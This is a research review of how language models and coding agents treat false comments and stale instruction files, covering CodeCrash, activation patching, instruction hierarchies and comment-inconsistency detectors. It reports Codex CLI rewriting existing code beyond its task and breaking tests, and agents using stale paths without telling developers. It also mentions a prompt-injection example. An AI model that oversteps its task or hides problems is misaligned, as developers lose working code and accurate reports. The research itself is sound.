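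After consulting a document, agents ran a test within their next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. The gap remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the task. Agents may consult documents when they have nothing ready to test, so the gap doesn't show that reading made them careless. The researchers found no case of an agent explicitly checking code against a document, but their logs recorded actions and not the model's full reasoning, so an agent could have made the comparison without it appearing in the logs.

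## What do language models do when a comment contradicts the code?

Researchers use output prediction to study how a model interprets a comment that contradicts the code, because agents' logs don't show this. The model reads a short program and an input, then predicts what the program will return. Gu, Rozière and colleagues built a widely used set of these questions, CRUXEval, from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Running a function gives the correct answer, so nobody has to judge it. To study conflicts, researchers add a false comment, which doesn't change the program's result, and check whether the model's answer changes.

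Macke and Doyle found that giving models documentation from the wrong function made their predictions worse. This result doesn't show whether the models relied on the false text or were just disrupted by it. Abdelsalam and colleagues separate these possibilities by sorting answers into four groups: those that match only the execution, only the comment (or a misleading name), both, or neither.

Suppose a model has to predict what the shop's discount function returns for 0.55. The code returns `min(0.55, 0.60)`, which is 0.55, but according to the comment it should return 0.50. A model that answers 0.55 has followed the code, one that answers 0.50 has followed the comment, and one that answers 0.60 has followed neither.

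| Input | Result by the code | Result by the comment | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Nothing about the conflict |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Whether the model followed the comment |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | The same, and whether it noticed any limit at all |

With an input of 0.55, a model could get the right answer by repeating the input without reading either limit. With an input of 0.70, repeating it would be wrong according to both the code and the comment.

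For an input of 0.55, the correct answer is 0.55 even if the shop's real limit is 50%, because the model only has to say what the program does. A high score on this test therefore shows that a model can read code accurately despite a false comment, but not that it would fix the mismatch correctly.

### False comments in short programs

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the largest published test of this kind, tested 17 models on 1,279 questions. CRUXEval supplied 800 of them and LiveCodeBench, which uses people's solutions to programming puzzles, supplied 479. The researchers removed the original comments and then altered each program without changing its result.

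Some of the alterations added false text, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked. One set put generic false comments at loops, conditions, assignments and similar places, for example a comment that a variable has no effect on the result. A second set put the same kind of message in print statements, which run but don't change what the function returns. A third added a plausible but wrong hint about the answer, such as "returns 0.50 here" for the discount function. The remaining alterations renamed variables, complicated conditions and added code that never runs, which made the code harder to read but added no false statements.

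Accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% when the models answered directly and 13.8% when they reasoned step by step first. These falls are relative, so a model that had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would get about 46 right after a 23.2% fall.

Neither average measures the effect of false comments alone. An earlier version of the paper, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives the results for each type of change and each type's weight in the average.

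| Change to the program | Fall, direct answer | Fall, step by step | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder-to-read code, no false text | 24.6% | 14.6% | 1/2 |
| Generic false comments | 24.1% | 14.9% | 1/8 |
| False messages in print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% | 1/8 |
| Plausible wrong hints | 19.7% | 6.2% | 1/4 |

With these weights, the direct results do average 23.2%. The step-by-step results average 13.2%, slightly less than the 13.7% printed in that version. With generic false comments alone, the models lost about a quarter of their correct answers when they answered directly and about 15% when they reasoned first.

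The averages combine very different results from individual models, and a model that handles one kind of false comment well may do badly with another. Answering LiveCodeBench questions directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.8% correct to 66.7% with generic false comments and 41.8% with wrong hints. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern, falling from 66.0% to 31.7% with the generic comments and 53.1% with the hints.

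Wrong hints also lowered accuracy more on harder programs, by 17.8 percentage points on LiveCodeBench compared with 7.1 on CRUXEval's short functions. Lam and colleagues suggest that models rely more on a hint when they can't easily work out the answer themselves. If so, comments in a large, complicated project could mislead a model even more, though the experiment tested nothing more complex than puzzle solutions.

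The damage also depended on the task. In input prediction, a model sees a function's result and has to find an input that would produce it. Generic false comments did no harm here and raised direct accuracy by 4.2% on average. Several inputs can produce the same result, and the comments seem to have encouraged models to skip parts of the program they didn't need for a valid answer. Wrong hints still lowered accuracy by 20.0%.

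A stale comment usually fits the rest of the project and describes a function's general behaviour instead of giving the answer for one input, so none of the false comments closely resembles one. The comment "Never more than 50%" is more specific than CodeCrash's generic comments and less direct than its hints. The percentages show that false comments can change how a model reads code, but they don't measure how often a real stale comment would do so.

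### Reasoning helps, but it can run away

Working through a program line by line reduced the loss from wrong hints by more than two thirds, but it helped less with false print messages. The program executes its print statements, so models that traced the execution often copied the messages into their reasoning and then relied on them. Stripping comments would not remove these messages.

Telling models to ignore comments didn't reliably stop false ones from misleading them. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly without false comments and 39.7% with them. Telling it to ignore comments and other non-code text raised its accuracy with false comments only to 41.8%. The instruction helped more when the model reasoned step by step, raising accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, but that was still well below the 92.1% it reached without false comments. GPT-4o gained about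 two points at most from the instruction.

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The models answered at least 93% of the unaltered questions correctly, and most changes to the code had little effect on their accuracy. But comments that hinted at a wrong answer made OpenAI's o3-mini much less accurate on LiveCodeBench, and the drop was larger when the model reasoned more. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 79.3% at the low reasoning setting and from 100% to 71.6% at the high one.

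DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about one point or less on the same questions, but DeepSeek-R1's average token use rose from 906 to 2,597 and QwQ-32B's from 1,518 to 3,713. A false comment could therefore greatly increase an agent's token use even when it doesn't change the answer.

In four of the 479 LiveCodeBench tasks, QwQ-32B reasoned for more than 32,000 tokens. Conference slides by Lam and colleagues describe one case, in which the model had correctly worked out that the program returned −1 before it reached a comment that gave the answer as 12. It repeatedly tried to show that 12 was right, but got −1 each time it traced the program. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" became steadily more frequent, and the output ended in more than 12,000 repetitions of "Hmm". The researchers call this "Reasoning Collapse" and report it for only one model.

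### Do the wrong answers follow the comment?

CodeCrash's main figures count correct answers, so they don't separate errors caused by a false comment from unrelated mistakes. Abdelsalam and colleagues also examined wrong answers, using 45 sets of three short Python functions they had written. In the first function of each set, the code agreed with the names and any comment. For the second, they changed a word in a comment or name, such as "even" to "odd", but kept the code the same. For the third, they kept the original names and any comment but changed the code, such as a 0 to a 1.

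Four small open models predicted the output of each function. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Words and code agree | Words changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Conflicts lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers were the ones implied by the misleading comment or function name. Depending on the model and the type of conflict, these made up as much as 49% of all answers and often outnumbered the correct ones. The models had often predicted what the program described by the comment or name would do, rather than simply losing track of the actual program.

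We can't infer much about ordinary code from the size of the fall, so the study is better evidence of how models go wrong than of how often they do. The researchers kept a conflict only if it had misled at least one of the four models, which makes the average fall larger than it would be for conflicts chosen at random. They also counted names and comments together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from comments. Models of this size are also much weaker than those that run today's coding agents.

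### Where the conflict takes effect inside the model

Abdelsalam and colleagues chose small open models so they could examine the models' internal activity. Each model processes text through 28 or 32 layers, and at every layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two nearly identical texts and save the activations from the first. They then rerun the second text, replacing one token's activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the model's answer moves towards its answer for the first text, that token and layer carry information that affects the choice.

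For example, suppose the code returns True, and the model reads one version with "even" in the name or comment and another with "odd". Let m be how strongly the model prefers True to False, measured as the difference between the scores it gives the two answers. The effect of a patch is then

recovery = (m after the patch − m before the patch) / (m in the saved run − m before the patch)

If m is −2 in the run with "odd" and +2 in the saved run with "even", a patch that moves it from −2 to 0 has a recovery of 0.5. Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves m unchanged and 1 if it moves m all the way to its value in the saved run. The method works only if both texts have the same number of tokens in the same places, which is one reason the functions were so short and the changes so small.

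The most influential position moved toward the end of the prompt in later layers. Around layer 2, it was the changed word or piece of code, with a median recovery of 1.01. Around layers 10 and 11, a few tokens between the change and the end of the prompt carried part of the difference, with a median recovery of 0.52. From around layer 23, the difference had reached the last token, where the model produces its answer, and the median recovery was 1.00. In one function about even and odd numbers, the token in between was the 0 in the code's test for evenness, which suggests that the false word had changed how the model represented the code itself.

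The high figures at the two ends are expected. In the early layers, swapping the activations of the only word that differs is almost the same as swapping the word, and in the late layers, copying the last token's activations is almost the same as copying the answer. The middle layers are more informative. In half of the runs, at most one token there had a substantial effect, so conflicting information seems to pass through a few specific places instead of spreading across the whole program.

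Abdelsalam and colleagues hope tools could one day monitor such places and warn a developer when a model relies on a misleading comment. Their results show where the information is, but not which parts of the model move it there or why the model so often follows the comment. A usable warning would also have to work on longer programs, where there is no matching version without the conflict to compare against.

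### Tests that adopt the comment's error, and tests that miss it

Agents seldom have to predict outputs, but they often write tests, which require predictions. An agent that writes `assert allowed_discount(0.55) == 0.50` is predicting that the function returns 0.50, and the assertion fails on the shop's current code. Abdelsalam and colleagues asked the same four models to write three assertions for each function and then ran them. Changing the words lowered the share that passed by 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and changing the code lowered it by 30.3 to 43.9 points.

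Between 18% and 42% of the assertions expected the value implied by the misleading comment or name, while 9% to 23% expected some other wrong value. The study counts assertions that follow the comment as wrong because they don't match the code, but if the comment is right and the code has a bug, the developer needs the test to fail. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* examines the opposite problem, where a test copies the bug from the code and passes. A failing test reveals the disagreement whether the comment or the code is right, unless the agent changes the expected value just to make the test pass.

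Some assertions could not reveal the conflict because the code and the comment give the same result for the input being tested. For the discount function, the results differ only for rates above 0.50, so `assert allowed_discount(0.30) == 0.30` gives no evidence about which limit is right. A developer who sees it pass may still take it as a sign that the code and its documentation agree.

Up to 15% of the assertions in the study were of this kind, and the proportion could easily be higher in real projects. If a comment says "odd" where the code tests for "even", every whole number reveals the conflict, so a model is unlikely to miss it. A disagreement about a limit or an empty list affects only some inputs, and a model that chooses typical values may miss all of them. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem by choosing inputs for which the comment and the code imply different results,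 but it would first have to notice that they disagree.

All four models wrote fewer correct assertions when the researchers had changed the code than when they had changed the words. This is possibly because other names in the function may still match the code after a change to a single word, whereas all the words contradict the code after the code itself changes. Comments go stale when code changes, so the case the models handled worse may also be the more common one.

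### What is known about newer models

The models in CodeCrash date from 2024 and early 2025. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied CodeCrash's alterations to new problems and included later models. Accuracy fell by 14.1% on average. That average again combines results for false text with results for code that is merely harder to read, and it doesn't show whether the newer models did better than the older ones.

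Nobody has yet published results on how well frontier models released in 2026 predict the output of code with misleading comments, but related studies give some idea of what to expect. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) altered CRUXEval's inputs and rewrote its programs without changing their meaning, and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped substantially. It didn't test false comments, but it shows that a leading model still couldn't predict a short function's output with full reliability. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, did test GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with deceptive comments, but the task was security review rather than output prediction.

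Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*. They tested seven models, again including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 456 Java methods with their documentation, and introduced errors into the documentation, the code or both. They prompted the models not to assume that either source was right, to report any conflict, and to rank the sources by reliability.

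The seven models each noticed between 67% and 94% of the errors in documentation. Their detection rates were 21 to 43 percentage points lower when only the code had changed. They had trouble ranking faulty code as less reliable than the documentation. Six of the seven were about as confident when they missed a conflict as when they found one, much like the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment with assertions.

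This difference may come from the kinds of errors involved, since a contradiction alone doesn't show which side changed. A false sentence in the documentation can clash with the method's name or parameters, so a model may notice it without reading the code closely, whereas it has to work out what the code does to notice a wrong comparison there. The results fit those from Abdelsalam and colleagues' much smaller models, which also did worse at writing tests when the code had changed but the documentation had not.

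Ulfat and colleagues asked the models to look for conflicts, which an agent fixing a bug may never do. A model that recognises false text may also still act on it. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex, did worse at repairing a bug when given a wrong diagnosis than when they relied on their own. Yet when asked separately whether the wrong diagnosis pointed to the real cause, they usually recognised that it didn't. However, the diagnosis was given as an instruction, which the instruction hierarchy ranks above a comment in a file.

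## Does it matter whether text arrives as an instruction or inside a file?

The instruction hierarchy, which ranks system and user messages above tool output, may explain why agents follow an outdated instruction file even after reading code that contradicts it. A comment has no such advantage over the code, because the two usually arrive together as tool output.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

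OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. The version of October 2025 has these levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI's system messages and system-level rules |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model |
| User | Whoever uses the application |
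| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, file attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

Under these rules, a model first collects the instructions that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction or that a later message of the same rank has replaced. It treats instructions in tool output only as information unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them authority.

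The ranking is mainly a defence against prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model opens a web page containing a request for language models to add a certain link to their replies, and the correct response leaves the link out. Xu and Wu trace the training to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues and cite a 2026 dataset that strengthens the ranking in newer models.

The rule, applied strictly, would stop a coding agent from following a project's own conventions, so OpenAI makes an exception. When a user asks for a new feature, the model should act in line with instructions in AGENTS and README files "as well as relevant code comments". OpenAI assumes the request implicitly gives these sources some authority, even though the user hasn't mentioned them.

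The model still has to judge each instruction. OpenAI wants it to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could do serious damage. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. It should also consider where the text came from, trusting an AGENTS.md file in the current folder more than a text file in the downloads folder, and not trusting a random web page at all.

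Suppose the shop's discount function has the comment "Do not change this without asking the finance team". An agent loses little by stopping to ask, so under OpenAI's guidance it should probably comply. A comment to delete old order records before running the tests might also be genuine, but deleting records is hard to undo, so the agent should check with the developer first.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) reaches a similar position through different reasoning. It names Anthropic, operators (who build products on the model) and users as the three parties whose instructions count. Tool results and documents are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not carry them out directly, but should take them into account when deciding what the user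 wants. This reasoning would also lead an agent to ask about the finance comment, because the comment has no authority of its own but is good evidence that the shop's developers would want to hear about the change.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models don't yet fully match the specification, partly because training lags behind updates and can't cover every situation. Finding out what agents actually do with conflicting text therefore takes experiments, and most of the relevant ones concern instruction files.

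### How instruction files go stale

Like comments, instruction files go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first committing them. They also cite Treude and Baltes, who ran a consistency checker on 356 public repositories and found that 23.0% had instruction files that referred to missing code. These references may not all be errors, because a file can mention missing code for a good reason.

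Large projects with active maintainers have the same problem. For 13 days after Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file for agents still listed version 18. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that developers had already deleted.

An outdated line in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md has a more prominent place in the prompt than an outdated comment. Xu and Wu report that Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with a statement that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". But Anthropic's documentation for the product calls the file "context, not enforced configuration". No program forces the model to comply, so a line's effect depends on how the model weighs it.

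### Forty projects with conflicting conventions

To measure that effect, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules and passing tests. In each project, the existing code used one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. For example, the code might record messages with Python's logging library while the file specified `print()`. The agent had to add a feature that required four or five such choices.

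The choices covered 16 kinds of convention, including how to store money and how to signal errors. Each kind appeared in both directions. For example, some projects had logging in the code and `print()` in the file, and others had the reverse, so a model's general preference for logging could not produce the overall result.

The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The added sentence was an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

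| Outcome | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

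Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices matched the instruction file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, 91.4% matched the code.

Claude Code nearly always noticed the disagreement and followed the file anyway. In one final reply, it listed the modules that still used logging and said they "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as what needed correcting. A developer who read that reply would at least learn about the conflict. In 60 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI followed the file without mentioning any conflict.

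In the other 20 runs, Codex CLI changed the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20, the only test failures in the experiment. In one project, the agent replaced a named set of column types, `Column`, with plain strings, and the tests could no longer import `Column`. When the agents left the old code alone and wrote only new code in the other style, all the tests passed, so a team that relied on tests would not have discovered the inconsistency.

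### Does the route into the prompt explain the result?

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, since the file arrives in a user message and the code as tool output. They correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence placed among the instructions would reverse the outcome. Claude Code's emphatic introduction can't be the whole cause, because Codex CLI adds nothing similar and followed the file even more often.

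But the researchers never ran a direct test, which would deliver the same wording as an instruction in some runs and in an ordinary project file in others. The results therefore also fit a simpler explanation, that models treat a written convention as a better guide to what a team wants than the habits visible in its code. A new team member might well do the same. If so, the extra sentence works because it clearly states what the user wants, and it might work just as well elsewhere in the prompt.

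The experiment also lacked runs with no project instruction file, so we don't know how often the agents would have copied the existing conventions if nothing had opposed them. Another experiment, from *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi and colleagues) and summarised in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this gap matters. Agents chose the preferred way of writing the code in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with the existing code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard prescribed a worse practice. If existing code has so little influence even without a competing instruction, its low rank can't be the only reason agents follow the instruction instead.

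The content of an instruction also mattered. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration, although the instructions on those topics reached it the same way as the others. The instruction hierarchy may well contribute to the result, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

### Stale commands and paths in real projects

Both options in Xu and Wu's projects could produce working code, so an agent could follow the stale file without meeting an error. An agent that uses an outdated command or file path, by contrast, discovers the problem immediately. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three lines of this kind from active open-source projects: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Each line had been correct until developers moved the files it named.

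The researchers planted 22 small bugs and had Claude Code fix each one with the line left stale, corrected or removed. They did 732 runs in total, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and recorded whether the agent used the old path.

| Line in the instruction file | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
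| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

All three lines reached the model in the same kind of message, but their influence ranged from almost total to none. Whether the task required the information seems to have mattered more than the kind of message. Every fix to the first project ended with running the tests, while no task in the second needed the file whose location was out of date. With only three projects, we can't separate the effect of the type of line from the effect of the project it came from.

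Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. But the stale test command sometimes failed while appearing to succeed. It named a folder that no longer existed, so the test program found no tests and exited with an error. The agents had piped its output to `tail`, which prints only the last few lines, so the shell reported that `tail` had succeeded instead of reporting the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

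Sonnet usually recovered from the wrong command, but it made about two more tool calls per run, or a third more, than with the corrected command. This result was exploratory and was no longer statistically clear after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Deleting the command didn't save any tool calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

Agents told developers about the outdated information in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs in which they had used it, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the agents had only been asked to fix a bug, but the next agent to work on the project would encounter the same error.

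Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 reported a conflict in 79 of 80 runs in Xu and Wu's experiment, but here, with the same model, it did so in 17 of the 71 runs that used an outdated path. So we can't count on an agent to mention a stale line it runs into.

Putting a line in an instruction file doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it either. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues compared instructions from real projects with the commits agents made in those projects. They used a language model to write a small checking program for each instruction, and could check 2,053 instructions against at least one commit. Agents always followed 54.4% of these, sometimes followed 8.3%, and never followed 37.3%.

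Small samples partly explain this pattern. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, so their result could only be 0% or 100%. However, among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. The checking programs were also imperfect. In a sample of 94, human reviewers judged that 67 correctly tested the intended instruction.

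Compliance averaged 59.8%, well below the 90.1% in Xu and Wu's projects. Real instruction files contain more instructions, about 24 each in this dataset, and real tasks don't always force the agent to choose between an instruction and the code. Some of the ignored instructions may also have been out of date. A checking program records only whether a commit satisfied the instruction, so it would count an agent that sensibly ignored an outdated one as noncompliant.

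### Rules to obey and descriptions to check

One way to apply Xu and Wu's distinction between rules and descriptions is to ask which is wrong when a line of text and the code disagree. The line is a rule if the code is wrong, and a description if the line itself is wrong. For example, a team that never runs its tests is breaking the rule "Run the tests before you commit", but a team that has moved to logging has made the description "We use print for progress messages" false.

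Grammar often doesn't settle which of the two a line is, and many lines contain some of each.

| Line in an instruction file | What to obey | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Run the tests before you commit" | Running the tests | Which command currently runs them |
| "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`" | Nothing | Whether the handlers are in that folder |
| `pytest tests/ifds`, given as the command for one group of tests | Running that group of tests | Whether the tests are still in that folder |
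| "Use `print()` for progress messages" | Possibly the whole line | What the existing modules do, and which convention is newer |

The second line is one of Anthropic's own examples of a well-written instruction, and the third is the stale command from Mehtiyev and colleagues' study. An agent that treated the command only as a rule would run it and test nothing. If it discarded the line as false, it might overlook that the developers wanted those tests run. A sensible agent would find the tests in their new folder and run them there.

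Software can find some outdated descriptions, such as references to paths that don't exist. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses check paths whenever they load an instruction file, though they did not test the idea. Claude Code now has an audit command that looks for references to missing files and commands, and for instruction files that contradict each other. It proposes edits but makes them only if the user agrees.

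A line about `print()` is harder to judge. The team may have moved to logging and forgotten to update the file. Or it may have just decided to move to `print()` and not yet converted the old modules, in which case the file is newer than the code and new code should follow it. An agent that reads only the current files might not be able to tell which happened.

Xu and Wu treated the file as the outdated source in all 40 projects. Their one-sentence fix, which tells the agent to put existing code first, works under that assumption but would give the wrong result in a project halfway through a change. It would also be risky where a rule protects the program from a known error. Suppose an instruction file requires whole cents for all amounts of money because decimal fractions can cause rounding errors, but a programmer has used fractions throughout one module. An agent following the fix could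 copy the mistake into the next module.

The request to report each inconsistency has a much smaller downside, and it lets the developer correct whichever source is wrong. But the researchers added both instructions together, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would behave if a user asked them only to report conflicts.

### Why comments are a different case

Neither Xu and Wu nor Mehtiyev and colleagues changed any comments in source code, and their results don't transfer directly to comments. When an agent opens the shop's discount function, the comment about 50% and the code with 0.60 arrive in the same tool output, and the instruction hierarchy gives neither priority. If agents followed stale instruction files only because those files outrank the code, we would expect a stale comment to have no advantage over the code.

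But false comments changed many of the models' answers in the output-prediction experiments, where the comment and the code also arrived together. Those models were older or smaller than the ones in current agents, and they were predicting a result instead of choosing a style for new code. So we can't assume either that agents follow stale comments 90% of the time or that comments are harmless because they arrive as tool output.

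The consequences of choosing between sources also differ. An agent that uses `print()` in a project that uses logging has written inconsistent code that still works, but an agent that lowers the discount cap from 60% to 50% because of a comment changes what customers pay.

Xu and Wu's sentence may not apply to this case. It mentions "documentation", which an agent might take to include comments, but its instruction is to follow the code's "conventions", and a discount limit isn't a convention. An agent that applied it anyway would keep 60% and report the disagreement. If 50% is correct, the shop would go on losing money until somebody acted on the report.

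File contents can also arrive inside an instruction. A developer might paste the whole discount function into a request, which puts its comments in a user message. OpenAI wants the model to work out where the pasted material begins and ends, and to treat it as quoted text with no authority of its own.

The text of an instruction file can arrive either way. Claude Code normally delivers CLAUDE.md in a user message, but if the agent opens the file with its file-reading tool, the text arrives as tool output. The file can also contain HTML comments, written as notes for human maintainers. Claude Code removes most of these when it loads the file as instructions, but they appear in the tool output if the agent opens the file.

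## Can a mismatch be found by reading the comment and the code?

When an agent receives a comment and its code in the same tool output, it has to compare the two itself. Researchers built tools for this comparison long before coding agents existed. Many of these tools use a neural network that reads the text without running the program. They find real mismatches, even in popular projects, but they also raise many false alarms. Some defences against adversarial comments scan for suspicious wording instead of comparing the comment with the code.

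### Judging a comment as it stands, or as the code changes

*Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to detect a mismatch. In post hoc detection, a tool checks a comment against the current code, perhaps many commits after the comment became wrong. In just-in-time detection, the tool runs before somebody commits a code change, so it can compare the old version with the new one.

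Suppose the shop has just raised its discount limit from 50% to 60%.

| | Post hoc | Just-in-time |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | "never more than 50%" | "never more than 50%" |
| Code before the change | Not supplied | `return min(rate, 0.50)` |
| Code after the change | `return min(rate, 0.60)` | `return min(rate, 0.60)` |
| Question | Do the comment and the code agree? | Has the change made the comment false? |

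The old line shows which part of the code the comment described. If the comment was right before the change, the detector only has to work out whether the change made it wrong. But the old line doesn't show whether the programmer meant to raise the limit or mistyped the number.

A coding agent faces both forms. It has only the current version of an unfamiliar file unless it looks up the project's history, but when it has just edited a function, it still has both versions in its input. Most of the detectors described here accept only a comment attached to a whole function, such as a docstring, so the shop's developers would first have to move their comment out of the function body.

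### Learning from programmers' edits

Training a classifier requires thousands of comments labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Panthaplackel and colleagues took theirs from the histories of 1,518 open-source Java projects. They labelled the old comment inconsistent with the new code if a programmer had changed the method and its comment in the same commit, and consistent if the programmer had changed only the method. Their dataset, JITDATA, has 40,688 examples, split evenly between the two labels.

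Researchers compare detectors by precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of real mismatches that the detector finds), and often combine the two in an average called F1. *Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model* (Rong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects scores for both forms of the task. Three early neural networks had an F1 of 66% to 67% post hoc, when they received only the comment and the current code, and 77% to 78% when they also received the code change.

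Later models didn't always benefit from seeing the change. Longformer, for example, had an F1 of 86.4% post hoc and 78.3% just-in-time. Rong and colleagues trained CodeLlama further for the task and called the result C4RLLaMA. Its F1 was 89.0% post hoc. Its just-in-time F1 was 84.1% with changes written in the dataset's own notation, but 91.4% with changes in the standard format that programmers use.

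These scores measure agreement with the labels, and many of the labels are wrong because programmers often edit comments for reasons other than a mismatch with the code. Rong and colleagues' example of an inconsistent comment describes a function that "returns ether a JSONObject or a JSONArry", and the programmer's correction changed only the spelling.

In *CCISOLVER*, Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) audited 600 of the examples labelled inconsistent. Two experienced programmers judged each one separately and then discussed their disagreements. In 274 examples (45.67%), the old comment did not contradict the new code. The label was wrong for 111 of the 200 audited comments that summarise a whole method.

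| What the programmer had done to the comment | Mislabelled examples |
|---|---|
| Added or removed information | 219 |
| Reworded it | 23 |
| Fixed a typing error | 16 |
| Changed capital letters or a word such as "a" | 16 |

In one example from the largest group, a programmer shortened the comment "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" by dropping the words about the key, although the longer version was still true.

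*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier check in which the dataset's creators found errors in 26% to 28% of the "inconsistent" labels. The higher figure in the later audit may reflect a stricter standard. Zhong and colleagues count only contradictions, whereas another reader might call a comment inconsistent if it omits something important that the code now does. The creators also found errors in 8% to 12% of the "consistent" labels. Such errors can arise when a programmer forgets to update a comment, which is the mistake a detector should catch.

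Zhong and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, CCIBench. They removed duplicates and trivial edits, and kept an "inconsistent" example only if at least two of three language models agreed with the label. For the most reliable part of the test set, they chose inconsistent examples that all three models agreed on and people confirmed.

GPT-4o was one of the three models, but it found only 74.67% of those same mismatches when the researchers later tested it as a detector with different worked examples in the prompt. An agent's judgement of a comment could also depend on what else is in its prompt.

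Their own detector, CCISolver, uses a small network that takes the comment, the new code and the change as input. During training, GPT-4o repeatedly wrote new examples like the ones the network got wrong, which helped raise its F1 on CCIBench to 89.54%. CCISolver passes the comments it flags to a larger model, which rewrites them to match the code. In the shop example, it would change "50%" to "60%", even if the finance department's limit is still 50%.

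### A small model that reads labelled edits

*Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025), presented at the SANER 2026 conference, improved on these scores by changing how the model receives the edit. The method marks each stretch of code as added, deleted, replaced or kept. Earlier detectors used similar marks but mixed old and new code in one sequence. The new method gives the model the removed code first, then the new code, the comment, and finally the whole marked-up change. For the shop's edit, 0.50 would be in the first part and 0.60 in the second, so the model could match the comment's "50%" to the value that was removed.

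The model has about 110 million parameters. It reached an F1 of 93.38% on CCIBench, compared with 88.51% for the best of three fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each. Most of the method's benefit came from the marked and separated edits. F1 fell to 90.23% without them, but only to 93.06% without the other addition, an extra training objective.

The comparison shows that a detector can do this task well without a large model, if it gets a clear account of what changed. It isn't a clean test of model size, because Nguyen and colleagues trained all of the small model but only a small set of added parameters in the larger ones, which they had also compressed to save memory.

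### The same detectors in real projects

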